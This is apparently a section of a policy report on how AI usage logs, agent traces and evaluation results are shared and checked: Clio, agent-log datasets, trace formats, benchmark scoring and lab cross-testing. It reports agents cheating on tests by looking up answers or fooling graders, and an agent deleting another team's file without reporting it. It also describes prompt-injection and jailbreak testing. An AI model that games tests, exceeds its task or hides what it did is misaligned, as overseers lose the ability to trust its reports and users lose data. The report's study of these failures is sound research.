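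Researchers can also ask people to donate their records. An opt-in panel of 73,852 Americans shared a year of ChatGPT conversations with Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analysed 3.4 million of them and publishes only totals. Donated histories can correct what people say about themselves. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (Guntuku, 2026) surveyed paid participants in online studies, and one in eight admitted to having used AI on a study. Among weekly ChatGPT users who donated their histories, 68% had done so, though in only 1% of their submissions. The two groups differ, so under-reporting explains only part of the difference.

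Some donations are small or unusable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 transcripts that users of companion chatbots had donated, and kept 145 after removing short ones and role-play unrelated to the user's life.

### How Clio summarises conversations

The other route is for a company to keep its logs and publish summaries. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system works. Suppose a user asks Claude to write a caption for a video about small-business marketing.

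1. **Extracting features.** A small language model reads the conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wanted. It might write that the user wanted a social media caption about marketing. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Ordinary software counts things like the number of messages.
2. **Clustering.** Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then picks *k* central points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
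3. **Removing small groups.** Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Summarising.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details. The caption might end up under "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".
5. **Checking.** A model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio deletes those that could identify a person or a small group.
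6. **Sorting.** Clio arranges the groups under broader headings so that an analyst can browse them.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

To test Clio's accuracy, researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a second set about harmful subjects, partly because Claude tended to avoid writing realistic examples. Human reviewers checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate.

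These figures apply only to the subject of a conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that nobody has validated Clio's judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's feelings in this way. If asked to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is, which is the most important thing for a safety dataset to show.

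Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy protections by following 5,000 real conversations through the system. About 10% contained private information at the start and 1.5% did after the first summary. None of the final descriptions did, according to an automated checker that was right 98% of the time on test cases. In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with a set of real results, and they could not identify any user. But *CLIOPATRA* (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats and showed that an attacker who already knew a few facts about a person could extract their medical history in up to 65% of cases. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, who wrote the paper, argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical on its real system.

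The Clio results that outsiders see also cannot reveal an isolated case of serious misuse, because Clio removes small groups of conversations. Anthropic's own safety staff switch off that step when they use Clio, and they can trace results back to accounts. They have used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that was producing spam.

### What companies have published

OpenAI used a similar approach for *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Software classified about 1.1 million conversations, and none of the researchers saw what users had written, according to the HBS AI Institute. OpenAI now updates some of its figures regularly. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that one in five consumer messages is now a request for information, but that this share has grown less than OpenAI's earlier data showed. Without the logs, readers cannot tell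 which series is more accurate.

Companies publish less about misuse and failures. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week and reports that about 0.002% broke the company's rules on elections. If that percentage refers to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, and another sample of the same size could easily have contained two or ten. OpenAI has also published figures on conversations about suicide, which Mengesha and colleagues used for their estimates.

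Figures from different companies are also hard to combine. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic sorted conversations by the detailed tasks in a US database of occupations, while Microsoft and OpenAI used broader work activities from the same database. Someone has to match the categories before comparing the numbers, as people had to do with lists of software flaws before CVE.

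In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel of Stanford University as saying "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports. Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers and analyses real conversations to provide such a source.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside groups wrote questions and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

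The researchers were free to publish results that embarrassed Anthropic, but Anthropic checked every group description before handing it over. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them, mainly because they described how users got past its safeguards. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results.

The groups could not read Claude conversations to see whether their questions worked, so they tested the questions on WildChat, an open dataset. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative writing. An open dataset can help researchers use a closed one, but only to the extent that the two are similar.

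### Collections of agent records

Programmers often work in public, which makes coding agents easier to study than most.

| Collection | Size | How researchers got the records | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions | Programmers installed a logging tool and opted in | Early adopters |
| SpecStory exports | 14,789 sessions | Search of public code for saved chat histories | People who save and publish their chats |
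| AgentLogs | 635,886 sessions | Logs of GitHub's cloud agents on popular projects | Nearly all from one agent |
| AIDev | 932,791 proposed code changes | Public project pages | Results, not the steps that led to them |

*AgentLogs* (2026) has about 35 times as many sessions as SWE-chat. Programmers did not need to install anything, because GitHub's system had already written the logs. The paper also describes TraceLab, a collection from programmers' own computers that leaves out prompts, tool inputs and the agent's output. Evaluators' logs of agents taking benchmarks are complete, but the evaluators chose the tasks. The last row comes from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026).

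*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined the SpecStory files with 5,785 SWE-chat sessions. One source stored conversations as formatted text and the other as logs from a different tool. The researchers compared project names to make sure that no project appeared in both. Researchers may have to leave data out when formats differ too much. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) excluded from its main analysis all 911 Claude conversations in its copy of ShareChat because their structure did not match the others.

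A common format would avoid some of this work. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It records each step of a task, such as a call to a model or the use of a tool, as a "span". Each span has a start time, an end time and a link to the step that caused it, and all the spans in a task share a trace number. Additional conventions for generative AI standardise the names of details such as the model, the tool and the amount of text processed. Anthropic announced support for these traces in October 2026 (*Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform*).

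Companies have their own reason to adopt the format, because it lets them use the same software to find faults in agents from several suppliers. As with CVE names, adopting it does not commit them to sharing anything. Recording what the user and the model wrote is also optional, so two companies can both follow the format and keep very different evidence.

### Recognising the same failure in two logs

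Suppose two companies use the same agent to delete old test records. In both cases the agent connects to the live database, deletes customers' records and reports success. Company A keeps OpenTelemetry traces without any text, and Company B saves the conversation.

| Field | Company A's trace | Company B's conversation | Shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version | "Model X" | Model X, September version |
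| Agent software | Name and version | In the file's heading | Agent Y, version 4 |
| Instruction | Missing | "Clear out the old test records" | Delete test records only |
| Action | Used the database tool | Text of the command | Deleted records |
| System affected | Server's address | Database name in the command | Live customer database |
| Outcome | "OK" | "Done!" | Customer records lost |

A computer could not match these logs by itself. Company A has to add the instruction from another source, and Company B has to find out which version of the model it was using. Both logs also record a success, because the database carried out the agent's command, so somebody at each company has to add that the customers' records are gone.

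All six fields help to show that the companies have seen the same failure. The deletion might seem to be what the user wanted if the record left out the instruction, or routine tidying if it left out the system affected. The versions show whether the companies were using the same product and whether a later update fixed the failure. A name and a short description were enough for CVE because anyone with the software could examine the flaw, but once a company deletes its log, the shared record may be the only trace of what an agent did. Finding the cause would take more evidence, such as the kinds on SAFE's list.

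These fields would not show whether two companies had recorded the same event from different sides, as OpenAI and Hugging Face could have done in July 2026. Each record would also need the exact time in a common time zone and, ideally, a trace number that the agent's system had passed to the other company's system.

### Privacy and consent

Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous. WildChat replaces each internet address with a code, which is the same every time that address appears. *WildVis* (2024) presents a public search tool in which anyone can click on a code to find other conversations from that address. Each address has about five conversations on average, so a person who mentions their employer in one and an illness in another may be identifiable from the two together. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could link conversations, but also write that nobody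 could feasibly trace a conversation to an individual.

Later projects release less. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers designed, collected 1,726 usable conversations without user identifiers. The researchers plan to share them only with people who sign an agreement not to identify anyone. This prevents casual misuse, but it relies on recipients keeping their word, and the public cannot check the findings.

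Many companies are less careful with the same data when advertising is involved. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 chatbot websites and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent users' exact words. This makes privacy a less convincing reason for those companies to refuse supervised research, though it doesn't justify publishing logs.

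Consent has limits too. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) questions how many WildChat users read or understood the consent agreement. People who create a public link to show a friend a conversation have not agreed to join a research dataset, and no user can consent for a relative or colleague they write about. Donation gives people a clearer choice, but those who donate may differ from those who refuse. Researchers can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by recruiting a large panel and asking about age, sex and occupation.

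### Trade secrets and storage

Tamkin and colleagues write that companies face competitive pressure not to release usage data, because rivals could learn about their customers from it. Publishing broad categories of use reveals less than publishing conversations. Anthropic left business customers out of its pilot, so the results don't cover how agents behave inside companies, where many of the most serious failures could happen.

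Storage is fairly cheap. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports that 5,850 SWE-chat transcripts take up 10.4 gigabytes, or about 1.8 megabytes each. A company with a million such sessions a day would produce about 650 terabytes of logs a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a year's logs would cost about $13,000 a month. Security and legal exposure are more serious concerns, since thieves can steal stored logs and courts can demand them.

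Some business customers therefore insist that AI companies keep nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise in which the logs stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, while Anthropic can still look for misuse. Evidence of a failure would survive, but an investigator might need the customer's help to get it.

### What outsiders can check

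| Release method | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations, as in WildChat | Whether each example supports the finding, and whether another definition changes the result | How common the behaviour is among ordinary users |
| Public links and screenshots | What people chose to show | What they left out, and how often it happens |
| Donated histories with restricted access | Approved researchers can repeat the analysis | The conversations, for everyone else |
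| Full agent logs with public code | Each recorded step, and sometimes a rerun of the task | Work on private projects |
| Agent logs without text | Timing, order of steps and tools used | What the user asked for |
| Company summaries | Whether the published totals add up | Whether conversations fit their categories |
| Outsiders' questions, run by the company | Whether the results answer a question the company did not choose | The conversations, and any results the company removed |

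Full records allow the most thorough checks. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examined 100,000 WildChat conversations for failures, and anyone who disagrees with its labels can read the same conversations. But even full logs may not be enough to repeat what an agent did. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) started with 8,866 SWE-chat sessions and kept only 206, or 2.3%. Many of the others had missing files, private components or code that the researchers could not restore. Some involved no code changes or came from programmers with too few tasks.

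Researchers with access to a company's logs can also repeat their analysis on public data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) did this with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the public WildChat collection. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft could follow users through their accounts, while WildChat has only hashed IP addresses. The study also left out WildChat conversations from September 2024 onwards to exclude most activity that did not look like conversation. Outsiders have more reason to believe the private result if the public data shows the same thing. If the results differ, nobody outside the company can tell whether the users or the analysis caused the difference.

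## How can evaluation results be shared between laboratories, testers and the public?

A benchmark run records a model's behaviour but no real users, so sharing the results avoids most of the privacy problems of sharing chat logs. Testers can share the test items, the code that runs the test, the scores, and transcripts of everything the model did.

| What the tester shares | What an outsider can check | What release can do |
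|---|---|---|
| Test items | Whether the questions make sense and the expected answers are right | Leak answers into training data, or spread dangerous knowledge if the questions concern weapons |
| Test code | How the test works, and whether a second run gives a similar result | Show developers how to tune a model to the scorer |
| Scores | Whether the totals add up and how models rank | Mislead buyers, or point attackers to the weakest model |
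| Transcripts | Whether the model earned each point | Reveal answers, trade secrets and working attacks on a model's safeguards |

### What transcripts reveal

The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks. With an ordinary prompt, they passed 41.5% of the time on average. Dreadnode then audited every transcript, and Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answer from the test's own files. The share of tasks they solved honestly was

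41.5% × (1 − 0.371) ≈ 26.1%

Anyone who saw only the scores would have overestimated the average model's ability by more than half, and some models' ability fivefold.

Government testers also look for cheating in transcripts. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, built a tool that uses a language model to search its own logs. CAISI found models that had used leaked solutions and others that had fooled the grader. The UK AI Security Institute uses a similar monitor and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

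Auditors can reach very different figures for cheating. Kouremetis mentions that the US government's audit of one hacking benchmark found cheating in only 0.3% of logs. The two audits may have covered different models and defined cheating differently, and outsiders would need both sets of transcripts to find out how much each difference affects the results.

Test designers can also make cheating easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a test with shortcuts planted in its tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. The release includes every task environment and transcript, so outsiders can check the whole result. However, developers can also use the release to train their models to avoid these shortcuts without stopping them from taking others.

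Companies are more reluctant to release transcripts of real incidents. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a US congressman, asked OpenAI for logs of the security incidents it had disclosed in July. OpenAI referred him to its blog post, a conference presentation and assessments by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Casar called this insufficient because OpenAI had still not released the logs.

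Complete logs of a successful attack could help someone repeat it, so OpenAI may have had a good reason to withhold them. A company can instead let outsiders investigate and publish their conclusions. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face breach in late August. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement, and METR has to trust that OpenAI showed it everything important.

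### Sharing test code

UK AISI wrote Inspect, a free framework that handles the parts most tests have in common, such as sending prompts, giving an agent tools and scoring its answers. UK AISI counts more than 240 contributors to it. The testing organisation Apollo Research abandoned its own software after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo wanted features such as secure "sandboxes", which isolate an agent from other systems, and estimated that building them itself would take months. It would have gained these features even if nobody else had used Inspect, so the framework did not need many existing users to attract new ones.

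The tests are in a companion collection, Inspect Evals, which UK AISI created in 2024 with the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. It opened with dozens of tests, many of them existing benchmarks, according to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) report in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that it had more than 70 after eight months. UK AISI now advertises over 200 on the project page, *Inspect AI*.

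Contributors reach more users, since anyone with Inspect can run their tests, but somebody has to review the code and repair it later. Abbas and colleagues organised contributors into managed cohorts to handle the growing number of submissions.

The collection has since become more selective. According to *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, Generality Labs, the London non-profit that now maintains it, accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Other people can list a test in a register that links to their own copy of the code. Like MITRE's decision to let software makers number the flaws in their own products, this spares the central team some of the work. Generality Labs asks users who find a fault in a test to upload the logs that demonstrate it.

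### A common format for scores

Evaluation scores are scattered across papers, leaderboards and company blogs, in formats that are hard to combine automatically. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) adds that different testing software can produce different scores. It presents a standard format for recording results and a public database, both from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions.

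The coalition launched the project in February 2026 and made it easy to add existing results to the database. The project's software converts the output of Inspect and two other testing frameworks, and can import results from popular leaderboards. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that the project has collected results for nearly 5,800 models across 633 benchmarks.

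These totals are a poor measure of critical mass. One person with a converter can add a whole leaderboard, so the totals do not show how many people contribute or whether new results would keep arriving without the organisers. Comparing models requires results from the same test, and the totals do not show how many models have them.

EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how testers can make a score appear on the model's Hugging Face page, with a link back to the full record. People choosing a model are likely to see the score, which could bring recognition to the tester who contributed it. But a developer gains nothing from advertising a bad score this way.

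A record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* gives Grok 2 a score of 0.03846 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Arcadia Impact ran the test, and the record names the version of Inspect it used. One right answer out of 26 would give that score, and a second would double it, so readers also need to know how many questions there were.

Two other projects rely more on a central organisation. Epoch AI's benchmark database combines scores from tests its staff run with scores others have published. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes some prompts from its safety benchmark, AILuminate, for practice and keeps others secret for official tests. The practice prompts show outsiders what kind of questions the benchmark contains.

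### Why two scores for one model can differ

Suppose two testers give the same model the same 100 tasks, and one reports a score of 25% and the other 61%. With clear instructions, the model always solves 20 of the tasks, has a 25% chance of solving each of another 40, and cannot solve the last 40 without help.

Tester A allows one attempt and no internet access. A's prompt also fails to mention the required answer format, so the scorer rejects correct answers to five of the easy tasks. The model passes the other 15 and, on average, a quarter of the 40 uncertain ones:

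15 + 40 × 0.25 = 25

Tester B explains the format, so the model no longer fails the five easy tasks. B also allows five attempts at each task and counts it as passed if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of passing an uncertain task rises to 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.763. B also gives the model web search, and it finds published answers to ten of the tasks it could not solve.

| Set-up | Average number of tasks passed |
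|---|---|
| Tester A | 25 |
| With the answer format in the prompt | 30 |
| With five attempts as well | 50.5 |
| With web search as well (tester B) | 60.5 |

Both testers reported their results honestly, and neither score is simply the model's true ability. A's score suits someone who needs the answer right the first time. B's is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, although the ten looked-up answers would not help with a task that nobody has solved.

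A record that explains the gap needs at least these fields:

| Field | Tester A | Tester B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Same | Same |
| Test version and number of tasks | Same, 100 | Same, 100 |
| Full prompt | No answer format | Answer format included |
| Tools and internet access | None | Web search |
| Attempts, and how the tester combined them | One | Five, any success counts |
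| Scoring rule | Rejects wrong format | Rejects wrong format |
| Check for copied answers | Not needed, no internet | None |

The last field shows that B's score may include answers the model looked up, and counting those answers requires the transcripts. For agents, a record should also give the limits on time and computing power, since a longer run gives an agent more chances to correct its mistakes.

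Prompts can also change a score by changing how often a model cheats. In Dreadnode's study, the strictest warning reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the warnings made four models cheat more. A record that the model was told not to cheat is therefore incomplete without the wording of the warning.

People designing the EvalEval format asked whether two runs of one model with different settings should share an identification number. They decided to give every run its own, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*. This keeps the two scores in the example separate, but readers need the other fields to find out why the scores differ.

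### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results that August. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests, which compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public, but each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

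OpenAI's tests covered four subjects.

| Subject | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions over the user's | Claude models did very well, slightly better than o3 when the two conflicted |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up |
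| Scheming, such as deceiving people to reach a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

Anthropic tested how OpenAI's models handled misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), sabotage and self-preservation. It found none of them seriously misaligned and considered o3 the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports.

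OpenAI warned against exact comparisons between its models and Claude. The results depended on details that a score alone would not show. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude messages from conversations in which people had tricked particular OpenAI models. Claude resisted them well, but might have failed against messages designed to trick it. In one jailbreak test, Claude did better with its reasoning switched off, and in another it matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for errors by the automatic grader.

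The exchange gave each company a new perspective on its models. Anthropic's tests included situations OpenAI did not normally examine, such as those testing whether a model would report wrongdoing. OpenAI found the exchange fairly easy to run and thought more standardised tools would make further rounds easier.

The companies were willing to publish each other's weaknesses even though they were competing fiercely. Earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. They published at the same time, so neither had to go first and hope that the other would follow. But the 2025 pilot cannot show whether rivals would continue such an exchange if one of them began losing customers because of it.

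### Gray Swan's tracker

A tester can avoid the cold start problem by producing all the scores itself. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its researchers write the tests, run them and publish the results.

One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report doing so. The benchmark has 25 such scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

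That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps could be. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an error range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the better models is uncertain.

Each model's score is an average over the scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A buyer might avoid the first model's problem by not using it for one kind of task, but could not avoid the second model's problem this way. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps readers tell such cases apart.

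A model's rank also depends on which risk is tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting "indirect prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the worst, with a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed. If the attacks were independent and equally effective, a success rate of only about 17% per attack would produce this result, since 1 − 0.83¹⁵ ≈ 0.94. The number of attempts therefore matters as much here as it did for tester B.

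Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has several gaps in its coverage. It has cheating results for only 20 models, compared with 54 for each of its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. None of its nine risk areas is specifically about nuclear or radiological weapons. The tracker tests models after release, so it would miss misbehaviour during development, when OpenAI's six published incidents took place. Its results from 25 invented scenarios also cannot show how often agents cheat in real offices.

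Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't judge whether a particular scenario was fair. They also depend on one company to keep testing, although members of the public help it find attacks. Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes to people who tried to break models' safeguards. Participants supplied 8.5 million conversations, and the prizes gave them a private benefit that contributors to most safety datasets don't get.

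The company also has a conflict of interest, because it sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts. It has published very poor scores for Google and SpaceXAI, which is some evidence of independence, but outsiders would need access to the tests to check whether it treats every developer equally.

### Why developers withhold bad results

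A developer whose model has a low cheating rate can use it to win customers, while one whose model has a high rate may lose them by publishing it. In theory, this difference could force almost every developer to publish. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if buyers assume the worst about sellers who stay silent, all but the worst sellers can gain by disclosing.

Suppose five developers have cheating rates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. If none of them publishes, a buyer can only assume the average, 17.2%. The first three have rates below that average, so they publish. The buyer now expects an average of 35% from the two that remain silent, which gives the developer with 20% a reason to publish too. Only the developer with 50% is still silent, and the buyer can infer that its rate is the worst.

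This argument holds only if buyers know that each developer has run the test and could easily publish the result. Buyers seldom know this about AI companies' internal safety tests. A developer can also publish selectively, as some did on Chatbot Arena. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can share bad results with one another in confidence, but buyers don't see those results.

A common format would encourage developers to disclose more, because buyers could see when a developer had left out the prompt or the number of attempts. An outside tester goes further by publishing the result whether or not the developer likes it. But it can test only the models it can access, and the most revealing tests often need the developer's cooperation, for example to switch off safeguards or supply internal logs.

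### What staff may tell outside testers

Employees handle much of this cooperation, and they may be unsure what they can share. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach independently, and OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak became METR's technical contact. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues on its safety team, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the breach.

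OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said it had reached this conclusion after "a thorough investigation". It also denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach.

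The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not act on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press.

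OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge who is right. Even if Korbak's job included talking to METR, a particular disclosure could still have broken the rules. OpenAI might have legitimate reasons for withholding more detail, such as protecting the information it says was mishandled.

The dismissals could discourage sharing whether or not OpenAI's account of them is correct. Employees who do not know which disclosure led to a colleague's dismissal have a reason to tell testers as little as possible, because they risk their jobs while the benefit of a better investigation goes mostly to other people. The researchers also fear that OpenAI will use the case to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside testers less access. If OpenAI's account is correct, other companies may worry that admitting testers will expose information they need to protect.

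A company and a tester could reduce both risks by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, which records staff may hand over and who decides in doubtful cases. Employees could then check whether the agreement allows a disclosure, and the company could more easily show that someone had broken the agreement.
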